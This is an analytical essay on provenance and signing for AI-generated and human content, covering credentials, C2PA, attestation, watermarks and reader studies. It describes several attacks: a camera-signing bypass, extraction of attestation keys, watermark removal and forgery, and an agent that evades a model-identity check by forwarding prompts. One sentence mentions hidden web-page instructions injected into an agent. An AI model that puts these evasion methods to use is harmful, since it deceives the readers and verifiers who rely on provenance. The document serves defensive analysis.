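Software for resolving DIDs needs more work. In July, members of the DID Working Group were still discussing how to get implementations to pass the resolver test suite, according to a W3C meeting log (2026). One member thought the version entered for one company was out of date.

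Tests of the systems that exchange credentials give higher figures, although they measure something different. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation completes digital identity conformance tests* (2026) reports pass rates of over 90% for the protocol that presents credentials and 87% for the one that issues them, in tests involving sixteen organisations. The OpenID Foundation (2026) opened the tests for self-certification on 7 August. *These are the test results for the Open API for Interoperable Traceability* (2024) reports pass rates between 55.6% and 100%, averaging 86.8%, in earlier tests for supply-chain credentials.

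These percentages measure how well different companies' products work together, not how likely a product is to detect a forged article. A verifier could pass nearly every test and still fail to compare the signer with the issuer.

### What to show the reader

Many programs show the result of all these checks as a single green tick. A reader can't tell whether the tick means that the signature is valid, that the issuer is on an approved list or that the text on the page matches the signed text. Many people will assume it means the article is true. A website can also display its own tick without checking anything, so the result should appear in the browser or app, outside the page.

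A short statement would be more useful:

> The text on this page matches the text that news.example signed. The signer gives the date as 1 December 2026. The signature does not show that the text is accurate.

The name should come from the DID that the software resolved, not from the credential's name field.

Software should also distinguish between four results:

| Result | What it means | Possible explanations |
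|---|---|---|
| Valid | The key signed this data, and the credential passed the other checks | The publisher signed it, or someone used the publisher's key |
| Invalid | At least one check failed | Tampering, harmless reformatting, an expired credential, a key the publisher has removed, or a software fault |
| Could not check | The software couldn't get what it needed | The resolver is offline, it doesn't support the DID method, or the publisher has deactivated the DID |
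| Missing | There is no proof to check | Nobody signed the content, a platform removed the proof, or a forger deleted it |

Resolvers already return different codes for some of these cases, such as 404 for a DID that doesn't exist, 410 for one its controller has deactivated, and 501 for a method the resolver doesn't support. An app that reports all three as "invalid" would make a defunct publisher's articles look like forgeries.

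When a picture's proof fails, "this copy differs from the signed version" is a better message than "this picture is fake". Sporny and colleagues define an error for failed proofs with the description "potential tampering detected", but a change made with no intent to deceive can cause the same error. Suppose 10,000 copies of signed pictures are in circulation, 10 of them are forged, and platforms have recompressed 3,000 of the genuine ones. If the proofs fail on all of these, only 10 of the 3,010 failures are forgeries, or about one in 300. The numbers are invented, but platforms do alter many files, and a careful forger would delete the proof or sign the picture again instead of leaving a proof that fails.

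Unless the source has promised to sign everything, a missing proof is no evidence either way about the content. If software warns readers about invalid proofs but shows nothing when a proof is missing, forgers can avoid the warning by deleting the proof. Warning about every unsigned page wouldn't help, because most of the web is unsigned and readers would soon ignore the message. But if news.example has promised to sign every article, an agent that takes articles directly from its feed can reasonably reject an unsigned one, because either the publisher has broken its promise or someone has interfered with the feed.

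## Does the proof show who or what made the content?

Running every check on an article from news.example shows which key signed it. Readers more often want to know whether a person or a model wrote the article, and which model, if any. The signature doesn't show this, because a signing program signs whatever data the key holder gives it.

### Four statements about one article

Suppose a credential names did:web:news.example as its issuer and gpt-oss-20b as the model. A reader could take it to support four different statements, and each needs its own evidence:

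| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This key signed these data | The signature and the public key |
| News.example controls this key | The DID document, something that ties the DID to the company, and no theft of the key |
| News.example made the article | A record from someone who saw how the article came about |
| gpt-oss-20b generated the text | Evidence from the model, from the machine that ran it, or from running it again |

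The signature supports only the first statement. Two examples show how far the others can be from the truth while every check succeeds:

- *Human text signed as a model's.* A columnist at news.example writes 800 words that libel a politician. The publisher expects a lawsuit and would rather blame a machine, so it enters "gpt-oss-20b" in the model field and signs.
- *A model's text signed as a person's.* A freelance writer gets 800 words from a chatbot, enters their own name as the author, leaves out the model field and signs with their own key.

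In both cases, the false part was already in the data when the signer signed it. Nobody altered the text, stole a key or broke an algorithm.

A signed model field is therefore the signer's claim about which model made the content. The signature shows who made the claim and makes it hard for them to deny it later, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Content Credentials also record claims. One of C2PA's sample records describes a background picture as "declared by the claim signer as generative AI", and the label for human edits is a declaration too.

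Testimony can still be good evidence. A company is probably right about which model it ran if its software fills in the model field automatically and it has nothing to gain from a false entry. The publisher in the libel example, by contrast, has a motive to lie.

A reader can check some of the signer's claims. Egami and Hamasaki include the prompt and a confidence score in their credential, and anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, give it the prompt and the signed text, and recalculate the score. This would catch a signer who invented the score, but not one who ran the same calculation on the columnist's text and signed the real result. The columnist's text would probably score lower than the model's own writing, but some genuine outputs score low too. Running the model again wouldn't show whether it wrote the text, because the printed sample gives a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model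 choose its words partly at random, and lists no random seed for repeating those choices.

### A camera that signed an AI image

An honest signer can also sign something it didn't make, as happened to Nikon in 2025. On 27 August the company released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera, with a function that signs pictures in the C2PA format. Nikon said the function "supports confirmation of image authenticity". Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to bypass it.

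The Nikon Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that lets the user lay a new exposure over a raw picture from the memory card. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used the picture as the first exposure. The signing camera signed the result as a picture it had taken.

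That was still a photograph of a screen. Horshack then made a version that involved no photograph of the picture at all, which he describes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*:

1. He had Google's Gemini generate a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet.
2. He wrote a program that encoded the picture in NEF, Nikon's own format for raw files.
3. He put the encoded data into a real NEF file from the camera that didn't sign.
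4. He loaded that file into the signing camera as the first exposure, and the camera signed the combined picture.

An online C2PA verifier accepted the picture. It came out in two tones because Horshack hadn't finished his colour conversion, but this didn't affect the signature.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, when Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced its notice. Later that month, Nikon invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch and emailed users that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the right decision, but it also removed the proof from every genuine photograph those cameras had signed.

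Revoking the certificates didn't stop the forgeries at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that cameras with a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The common checking tools also still accepted the forged pug image, because they didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. They rejected it when that check was turned on, and Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check the default.

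It is unclear whether Nikon has restarted the service. The driver site TousLesDrivers lists the changes in the camera's next firmware, and none concerns signing (*Firmware Nikon Z6III 2.01*, 14 October 2026).

The Nikon camera's key was never compromised, and its signatures were valid. Nikon meant the camera to sign what its sensor recorded, but it signed whatever its image processing produced, and one menu option let outside data in. A runtime that signs a chatbot's replies can have the same flaw. If it also sends out stored answers, text typed by an employee or a web page fetched by a tool, it will sign those too, with the model's name attached. Developers should list every route by which text can reach the signing program, and have the program sign only what came from the model.

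Sony's newer service tries to block one such route. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a signature that the camera applies at capture, together with a depth check that can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat picture on a screen. The licence covers only still images. The depth check would count against Horshack's first picture, which showed a flat graphic. Whether it would catch data that never passed through the lens depends on how the camera connects the depth measurement to the picture it signs.

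### Attestation from secure hardware

The columnist's false credential worked because readers had only the publisher's word for which model ran. Some processors can supply evidence that the operator of the machine doesn't control. They keep a program in protected memory, where the machine's owner can't read or change it, and sign a report about what they are running. The procedure, known as remote attestation, goes roughly like this:

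1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the processor and issues a certificate for the public half.
2. At start-up the processor hashes the program it loads, and the program hashes the model file.
3. The program generates a signing key inside the protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash and the new public key.
5. The program signs each output, along with the model's hash.

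A verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and the report, compares the hashes of the model and the program with published ones, and then checks the signature on the output. One of the hashes would not match if the publisher had swapped gpt-oss-20b for another model or changed the program so that a columnist could type in text.

In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100, a common processor for AI, the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed the largest models.

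Readers must still trust the manufacturer and the hardware, and the case for trusting the hardware is now somewhat weaker. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted Intel attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a program that never ran. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors. Intel and AMD don't aim to protect against attacks that need physical access. This is a serious gap for signed AI outputs, because attestation should remove the need to take the publisher's word, and the publisher either owns the server or can buy one. Intel's attestation also uses P-256 signatures, one of the types that publishers now have reason to distrust.

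Attestation is therefore most convincing when the publisher rents the machine from a large cloud company and has no physical access to it. The reader then has to trust that the cloud company didn't help the publisher tamper with it.

The reader also needs a way to tell which model the hash identifies. Anyone can hash the public gpt-oss-20b file and compare. If a company keeps its model secret, matching hashes show that two outputs came from the same file, but only the company can say what that file is.

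### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Mathematics can replace the trusted processor. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing some of the numbers in it. Running a language model is a long calculation, so an operator can prove that it ran a particular model on a particular prompt:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes billions of internal numbers without revealing them.
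2. It runs the model and records the intermediate results.
3. It rewrites the calculation as a large system of equations and generates a proof that the committed model, the prompt and the output satisfy them all.
4. The verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

A false proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography, so physical access to the server is no help to a cheat. The difficulty is the cost. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At that rate a 500-word article of around 670 tokens would take:

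```
670 tokens × 150 seconds = 100,500 seconds ≈ 28 hours
```

These figures are more than a year old, and proof systems have been getting faster, but a chatbot has to reply within seconds. For now the method suits rare and important outputs, or spot checks in which an auditor picks a few replies and asks for proofs.

Neither this method nor attestation restricts how the random seed is chosen. If the operator can pick the seed, it can run the model a thousand times, keep the answer that suits it and produce a valid proof of that run. Preventing this requires a seed the operator can't influence, such as a hash of the prompt combined with a random value from the user.

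As with the hash, a proof that "the model behind this commitment" wrote the text is useful only if someone has linked the commitment to a model the reader knows.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Attestation and proofs of inference both accompany the text, so they can get lost. A watermark is part of the text. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to sort the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and nudges the model towards green words. The halves change at every word, so a reader notices nothing. A detector with the key counts the green words and compares the total with chance:

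```
z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ √(all words ÷ 4)
```

A 200-word text would contain about 100 green words by chance. If the detector finds 140, z = 40 ÷ √50 ≈ 5.7, and unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100 million times. The software adds almost no delay. Google tested its own scheme, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million Gemini replies and found no loss of quality.

A watermark is good evidence if nobody is trying to deceive the reader, but an opponent can remove or forge one. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich spent less than $50 on queries to learn the pattern of several schemes, and could then remove the mark from a model's text or add it to other text more than 80% of the time. The columnist could have forged a watermark to support the false credential.

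Watermarks on pictures have similar weaknesses. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reviews attacks that remove a watermark by having another model redraw the picture, or that copy a watermark onto a picture that never had one. An attacker can also add a second watermark and claim to be the original owner.

With a model that anyone can download, the software that picks the words usually adds the watermark, so whoever runs the model can turn the watermark off. A missing watermark on text labelled gpt-oss-20b would therefore not indicate whether that model wrote it.

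Xu and colleagues use a watermark in AgentDID to check which model an agent runs. Anyone can detect the watermark with a public value, but only the model's owner can embed it. Before issuing a credential, the issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and looks for the claimed model's watermark in the reply. The fresh prompt stops the agent from replaying an old answer, but the agent could still forward the prompt to the claimed model, return that model's reply and use a cheaper model for everything else. It could also change models after it gets the credential. The paper's security proof assumes that the watermark is secure, and the paper reports no experimental results for this test.

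A fingerprint identifies a model from its behaviour, without a hidden mark in each text. For example, a model's owner can train it to give an odd answer to a secret question, then ask that question of a service suspected of running a copy. A tester can also send the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy, and compare the two sets of answers statistically. Stanford researchers did this in 2024 with 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the models Meta had released. If a publisher used one of those 11 and wrote "Llama" in the model field, the entry would be made in good faith but not quite accurate.

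The statistical test needed only about ten answers per prompt, but it examines a service at the time of the test. Someone who has only one article from last year cannot use it, because they have no service to query and far too little text to compare.

### Binding a picture to its author's seed

Lee and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence for pictures, which they presented at a security conference in November 2026. It works with latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These start from a grid of random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. Each starting grid gives a different picture, and a number called the seed determines the grid. Normally the software picks the seed at random. Lee and colleagues calculate it from the author's identity instead:

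```
seed    = HMAC-SHA3(identity; settings, encoded prompt, random bits)
picture = Model(settings, encoded prompt, noise from the seed)
```

HMAC-SHA3 is a hash function that also takes a key. Here the key is the author's public identifier, and none of the inputs is secret. The author can change the random bits to get another picture but can't choose the seed directly.

Suppose the author later finds a compressed copy of the picture on someone else's website. An adjudicator, which can be a program that anyone runs, settles the claim as follows:

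1. It takes the identity, settings, prompt and random bits from the author and generates the original again.
2. It generates thousands of other pictures from the same prompt and settings with random seeds.
3. It measures how similar each of these is to the original and fits a curve to the scores.
4. It measures the similarity of the copy and reads from the curve how often a random seed would do as well.

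A judge accepts the claim if that probability is below a limit, for instance 2^−50, which is less than one in a quadrillion. Lee and colleagues prove that a forger who wants to claim the picture under another identity can do no better than guess, as long as the hash function is sound:

```
chance of success ≤ number of attempts × 2^−50 + a negligible amount
```

The limit applies to each attempt. With 2^30 attempts (about a billion), the chance rises to 2^−20, or about one in a million. With 2^40 attempts, it is about one in a thousand.

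The figure of 2^−50 also depends on the shape of the curve. Counting such rare matches directly would take more than 2^50 pictures. The adjudicator uses only about 8,300 and assumes that high scores become rare in a regular way. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption down to a probability of 2^−17, using 131,072 pictures for each of 100 prompts. In that range, the raw curve sometimes made forgery look rarer than it was, by a factor of up to about four. The cautious upper estimate that the adjudicator uses overstated the probability of forgery for every prompt, by a factor of 4 to 16. Nobody has checked the curve from 2^−17 to 2^−50, a further factor of more than eight billion. The evidence seems to support well the claim that forgery is very unlikely, but not the exact figure of 2^−50.

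The scheme worked well on altered copies. Lee and colleagues used two versions of Stable Diffusion and tested added noise, JPEG compression, and slight rotation and cropping. Across 48 combinations of model, alteration and limit, with 100 prompts each, the judge wrongly rejected one genuine picture. Redrawing the pictures with another model, the attack that removes watermarks, never defeated the scheme. A signed hash would have failed on all these copies. The scheme needs a lot of computation, but only when a dispute arises. If each picture took two seconds, the 8,300 comparisons would occupy one processor for more than four and a half hours.

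The guarantee covers someone who claims the picture under a different identity, but not someone who generates a picture under the publisher's. The identity is public, so anyone can enter news.example's identifier, generate an offensive picture and show that its seed belongs to news.example. The scheme helps an author claim a picture, but it can't show that the named author made it. If news.example also signs the settings, prompt and random bits for its own pictures, a stranger's picture will have the right seed but lack news.example's signature. The publisher could use its DID as the identity, so that both proofs refer to the same identifier.

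The author also has to register the identity before generating the picture, and keep the exact model and software, because nobody can check the claim without them. For a company's private model, an adjudicator with confidential access would have to check the claim, and readers would have to trust the adjudicator.

### Asking the model to copy

Someone who wants to pass off human writing as a model's own can paste in their essay and ask a genuine model to repeat it word for word, without attacking any of these methods. The model really does output the essay, so the question is which methods would detect that a person wrote it.

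| Method | Result for a copied essay or picture |
|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Passes, because the approved program ran the approved model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Passes, for the same reason |
| Text watermark | Weak or missing, because a model that is copying has almost no choice of words |
| Seed bound to an identity | Fails, because other seeds would give nearly the same picture |

The last row follows from the comparison in step 2. If the prompt always produces the same picture, a close match is no longer rare, so the judge rejects the claim.

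Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can resist copying only if the signed record includes the prompt or a salted hash of it. An auditor who later gets the prompt can then check whether it already contained the whole essay. No cryptographic method measures how much of the work was in the prompt, so a person still has to judge cases where a writer supplies a detailed outline and six paragraphs of notes.

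### Proving that no AI was used

Many readers would prefer a guarantee that no model had any part in an article or picture. The methods above can't provide it. Each one shows that a certain process took place, but showing that AI played no part would require accounting for everything that happened before and around that process. For example, a writer can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into another computer. Even if that computer accurately recorded every keystroke in secure hardware, the record wouldn't show that the text came from a chatbot.

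The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose that 40 of 100 essays came from a model and that half of those have a detectable watermark. Removing the 20 marked essays leaves 80, of which 20 still came from a model, so the share falls from 40% to 25%. It can't reach zero while some models leave no watermark.

Cameras come closest to showing what made the content, because light from a real scene reaches the sensor. GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026) shows a sample report from Sony's service with the labels "Camera captured" and "No AI edit". Together with the depth check, these labels are useful evidence about a news photograph. But "No AI edit" does not rule out all use of AI. A photographer could build and photograph a scene designed by an AI model, and both labels would be correct.

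No sensor records the act of writing, so the best evidence comes from an observer. An exam supervisor who watched a student write an essay in a room without devices could sign a credential describing what they saw. The credential would be useful because it would make the supervisor's statement hard to alter, but it wouldn't make the statement more accurate, so a reader would still have to rely on the supervisor's honesty and attention.

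### Proof that the signer is human

Some projects try to show that a person rather than a program is behind an account. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed personhood credentials. An issuer checks each applicant once, perhaps by looking at a passport, and gives each person only one credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises for the same purpose. To use the credential on a website, the holder gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website receives a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same on later visits.

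Unlike new DIDs, these credentials are hard to collect in large numbers, because a company would need a thousand people to get a thousand of them. A website could therefore use them to limit each person to one account or to block someone permanently.

The proof doesn't show who wrote the text. A freelance writer who submits 800 words from a chatbot would pass, because the writer is a real person. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and someone who has unlocked a credential on their phone might let an agent use it all day. Requiring a fingerprint for every signature reduces this misuse, since it shows that a person was present when the device signed, but that person may have approved the text without reading it.

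A personhood credential therefore adds little for a publisher that wants to advertise human writing. It is mainly useful for limiting the number of accounts.

### Signing, copyright and responsibility

Copyright law also uses the word "author", but it requires creative work by a human, which a key can't supply. In *Who Owns the Output?*, Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025) describe how Kris Kashtanova registered a graphic novel in the United States in 2022 with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Kashtanova argued that writing and refining the prompts was creative, but the US Copyright Office decided in February 2023 that the pictures didn't qualify for protection. The Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to be its authors, and a federal appeals court confirmed two months later that a machine can't be the author.

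The "author" in Lee and colleagues' scheme is whoever ran the model with the right seed. That person might prove with near certainty that a picture came from their prompt and still have no copyright in it.

The proof may also leave out someone who has a right to be named as the author. Mezzi and colleagues point out that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors keep the right to claim authorship even after they transfer their economic rights. A freelance journalist who sells an article to news.example can insist on a byline, although only the newspaper's key appears in the proof.

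| What happened | Whose key? | Who is the author in copyright law? | Who answers for publishing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelance journalist writes an article and news.example signs it | News.example's | The journalist | News.example |
| A model writes an article from a one-line prompt and news.example signs it | News.example's | Probably nobody | News.example |
| Copycat.example copies the journalist's article and signs it again | Copycat.example's | The journalist | Copycat.example, which may also have infringed copyright |

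International treaties also protect information that identifies a work's author if it is attached to a copy, and a credential that names the journalist seems to qualify. Someone who knowingly removes such information without permission may be breaking the law. In the United States, Mezzi and colleagues note, the person suing must show that the remover knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement. Text that nobody holds copyright in cannot be infringed, so this protection probably does little for purely AI-generated articles.

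The last column of the table is the same whether a person or a model wrote the article. A publisher that prints a libel can normally be sued for it whoever wrote it, so the publisher in the libel example would gain less than it hoped from blaming gpt-oss-20b. A credential can support a claim of responsibility much better than it can support the model field. If an editor signs the statement "I approved this article and accept responsibility for it", the reader doesn't need to know how the text was produced. Signing makes the commitment, so the reader only needs evidence that the key belongs to the editor and that nobody else used it.

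## Does the proof show that the content is true?

An editor can sign a statement approving an article in good faith and still have the facts wrong. Checking the signature will not reveal the error. In W3C's data model, Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." After the software finishes its checks, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the article.

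### Verification and validation

Verification establishes only that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. Each verifier then uses its own rules to decide whether to rely on a claim for a particular use, a step called validation.

Suppose news.example asks gpt-oss-20b for an article about rental deposits. The model writes that in *Harlow v Denby* (2019) the Court of Appeal gave landlords seven days to return a deposit. No such case exists. The publisher's software signs the article, and every check passes. Three verifiers could then reach different decisions:

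| Verifier | Its rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A news archive | Keep everything news.example signed | Accepts |
| A tenants' advice site | Take legal claims only from law publishers | Rejects |
| A court's filing system | Look up every cited case in the law reports | Rejects |

The archive's decision is correct, because it only needs to establish what news.example published. The advice site would have rejected the article even if the case were real. Only the court's system finds the error, by checking the law reports, which are independent of the credential.

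Signing can also make an error last longer. If another website removes the invented case from its copy, the corrected copy fails verification because its text no longer matches the signature, while the false original still passes. Software that preferred verified copies would show readers the false version until news.example withdrew the credential.

The result is the same if an attacker planted the falsehood, for example through hidden instructions in a web page that an agent read while researching the article. To tell whether the falsehood was injected or invented, an investigator would need the prompts and the pages the agent read. Blocking the text requires a control that acts before release. Liu and Yu mention rule-based monitors and information-flow control, which limits what untrusted text can influence.

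### What a signed confidence score measures

A verifier might hope to use the confidence score that Egami and Hamasaki put in their credential, which is the average logarithm of the token probabilities. The signature protects this number from later changes, but a false sentence can easily score higher than a true one. Take two invented sentences of ten tokens each. The false one uses ordinary words throughout, and the true one contains a rare surname:

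```
False: ten tokens at 0.8                    score −0.22, typical probability 0.80
True:  nine tokens at 0.8, one at 0.001     score −0.89, typical probability 0.41
```

Averaging also hides errors in long texts. Suppose a 670-token article has the same score as the sample credential, −0.4548. If the model had given one token, the year of a court case, a probability of only 0.05, the score would have dropped to about −0.4586. That difference is too small to notice, although the year might be the one fact a reader needed.

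A publisher could make the score more useful by calibrating it. People would check several thousand of the model's statements, group them by score and work out what share of each group was true. Egami and Hamasaki report no such comparison, and their experiment didn't use the score to choose texts.

### Does signed metadata make reuse more reliable?

With their training experiment, Egami and Hamasaki tested part of their claim that structured metadata lets agents reuse AI-generated text safely:

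1. Three "teacher" models each answered every training prompt. The prompts came from ComplexBench, the test of complicated instructions.
2. For one training set, the researchers picked one of the three answers at random. For the other, they used the prompt's recorded requirements to pick the best answer.
3. They trained a copy of the "student", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each set.
4. GPT-5.1-mini judged the models' answers to new prompts with a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each requirement.

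| Model | Requirements followed | Prompts with all requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.02% | 33.24% |
| Teacher: gpt-oss-20b | 61.17% | 37.67% |
| Teacher: Qwen3-32B | 65.02% | 39.89% |
| Student before training | 44.91% | 13.57% |
| Student, random answers | 45.45% | 15.79% |
| Student, selected answers | 47.30% | 16.07% |

Selecting the answers added 1.85 percentage points to the share of requirements followed. Training on random answers had added only 0.54 points, so on this measure the selection mattered more than the extra training. On the stricter measure, the advantage almost disappeared. All six percentages in the last column fit a test of 361 prompts. If that was the test size, the student trained on selected answers fully satisfied 58 prompts and the other student 57. Egami and Hamasaki give a single figure for each model, without repeated runs,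 so a difference of one prompt could easily be chance.

The uncalibrated judge adds more uncertainty. Comparing the two training methods is still reasonable if the judge makes the same mistakes for both students. But if a similar model also picked the "best" answers, the student may partly have learned to write in a way that such models rate highly.

The experiment measures whether a text followed its instructions. The article about *Harlow v Denby* could have the right length, tone and headings, and meet every other requirement, even if its content were false. Unsigned metadata would have produced the same students.

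Egami and Hamasaki's planned trials with malicious agents should include agents that write false articles and sign them with their own keys. Only a rule about which issuers to accept can keep those articles out of the training set. If the agents only altered other publishers' text, the trial would make signatures look more useful than they are.

### When a signature makes an issuer answerable

Signing can still improve accuracy without proving that anything is true. Few readers can check a report from another country. They believe it because the newspaper would suffer if it turned out to be false. A signature extends this reasoning to copies of the article and to software that reads it:

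- *Responsibility:* The issuer can't easily deny having published the text, unless it can plausibly claim that someone stole its key.
- *Reputation:* Software can count how many of an issuer's articles later needed correcting, wherever it found them.
- *Corrections:* An agent that kept the credential can check its status again, learn that news.example has withdrawn the deposits article, and stop using it.
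- *Investigations:* The signed record leads from a false output to the organisation that released it.

A 2023 case shows how this can work with ordinary signatures. Two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after one of the lawyers signed a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He hadn't checked them. His signature made clear who was responsible for the filing, but it didn't make the cases real. The opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them, and the judge had the power to impose a penalty.

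A rough formula shows why all of these circumstances mattered. A dishonest issuer gains from a lie if:

```
gain > chance of detection × chance of tracing the issuer × cost to the issuer
```

Suppose a false article earns $200 in advertising and has a 5% chance of being detected. If news.example signs the article and would lose $100,000 in business if caught, the expected cost is $5,000, far more than the article earns. If the issuer is an anonymous DID that its owner can throw away, the chance of tracing the owner is close to zero, and so is the expected cost. The amounts are invented, but the expected cost is the chance of detection times the chance of tracing the issuer times the loss, so a signature deters nobody if any of the three is zero.

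An issuer can meet the condition of being known by appearing on a list of approved organisations or by having a long record. A DID with ten years of accurate articles is hard to replace, even if nobody knows who owns it.

Signing costs almost nothing, so it does not by itself make lying expensive. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) draws on signalling theory, which separates signals that depend on other people punishing liars from signals that are too costly to fake. The blue tick on X is now cheap. In July 2026, the European consumer group BEUC said it cost from $3 a month and complained that nearly all accounts pushing dubious investments have one.

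Someone has to check whether the content is true, but a chatbot's reply may have only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer. Publishing signed replies where journalists or researchers can sample them would help, but many replies are private.

Verifying identities may do less to reduce false content when the verification is displayed. Gizmodo quotes researchers who found that verifying social media users' identities reduced the posting of fake news, but only when the users got no badge. Users who volunteered for verification with a badge posted more fake news afterwards. The researchers suggested that the badge's added credibility may make people feel safer posting false content. News publishers may behave differently, but the finding suggests that the benefit comes from being traceable, which doesn't require a tick beside every article.

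LeeYouk built a prototype that makes reputation more visible. Creators describe how they used AI in a picture, and viewers can see each creator's earlier disclosures. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran, viewers consulted these histories, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That seems sensible, because someone who honestly labels a hundred misleading pictures would have a good disclosure record. A record of corrections would be better evidence of accuracy.

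Honest disclosure can also put a publisher at a disadvantage. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. A publisher that truthfully signs "gpt-oss-20b" may therefore lose readers to one that omits the model name, unless its reputation outweighs the loss of trust.

### Do readers take "signed" to mean "true"?

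The largest study of provenance labels on news found that they increase trust. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed article previews to 6,114 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway in late 2024. Some previews had no label, and others had one of three versions of a Content Credentials label. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the table gives the average change compared with no label:

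| Label under the picture | Trust in the news source | Credibility of the images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date, place and edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details and verification | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The gain in trust was slightly larger for less trusted outlets, such as *The Sun*, than for the BBC and other highly trusted ones.

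All the pictures were stock or editorial images, and none was AI-generated, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels help people reject false content. Trattner and colleagues couldn't verify the editing histories, so they used the same placeholder text in all the labels, and they made up other missing details. The increase in participants' trust in the sources was therefore partly due to information that nobody had checked. A forger could supply equally convincing details. This matters especially if the security analysis in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is right that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

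A smaller experiment shows more directly how people misread such labels. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, had 202 people in the United Kingdom and the United States choose and read news articles. Some saw a C2PA label on the pictures, some saw a new "Image Trust Score" of A, and a control group saw no labels. Of those who saw labels, 44% thought the label rated the article's trustworthiness, although it referred only to the picture. Every type of label raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture. Only 2% to 6% opened the label's explanation.

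The 44% combines both kinds of label, and people are more likely to make this mistake with a grade called a trust score than with a plain record of origin. But Forstner and colleagues accepted "how much of the picture is real/fake" as a correct interpretation. A signed record doesn't show that, so by a stricter standard more people misunderstood the labels.

Explaining a label may not solve the problem. *Virtual lab coats* (Geels, Graßl and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 525 and 590 participants, on posts by an unknown author. Some posts came with a verified identity and others with a verified credential, such as the author's job. The effects were unpredictable at first. After the researchers explained what the labels meant, participants took an authentic source as a sign of a credible message, and a verified credential made a post more believable even when the credential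 was unrelated to the post's subject. If a medical association issued a credential to news.example, readers might find the site's article on rental deposits more believable.

Meta says a new Facebook badge confirms identity and is not an endorsement, according to EMARKETER's *Facebook’s verified badge passes the trust burden to users*. Geels and colleagues' results suggest that many users will read it as an endorsement anyway. A sentence such as "The signature does not show that the text is accurate" is still better than a tick alone, but developers should test whether readers understand it.

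Many people won't notice a mark. In *User ID verification* (2025), a study by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, fewer than half of the participants noticed the blue tick. The tick made little difference to how participants treated general content, but they were more likely to follow verified accounts that posted about politics.

### Honest content that is unsigned or carries a warning

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject honest content because its proof is faulty. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information made people more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially those assembled from several sources. When the provenance information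 was incomplete or invalid, trust fell, and some participants disbelieved honest media. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the content.

There is less evidence that people avoid content with no mark. In Forstner and colleagues' experiment, two of the four recommended articles had a label each time, and the labels didn't significantly affect which articles people chose. That could change if signed articles became common enough for readers to expect a label.

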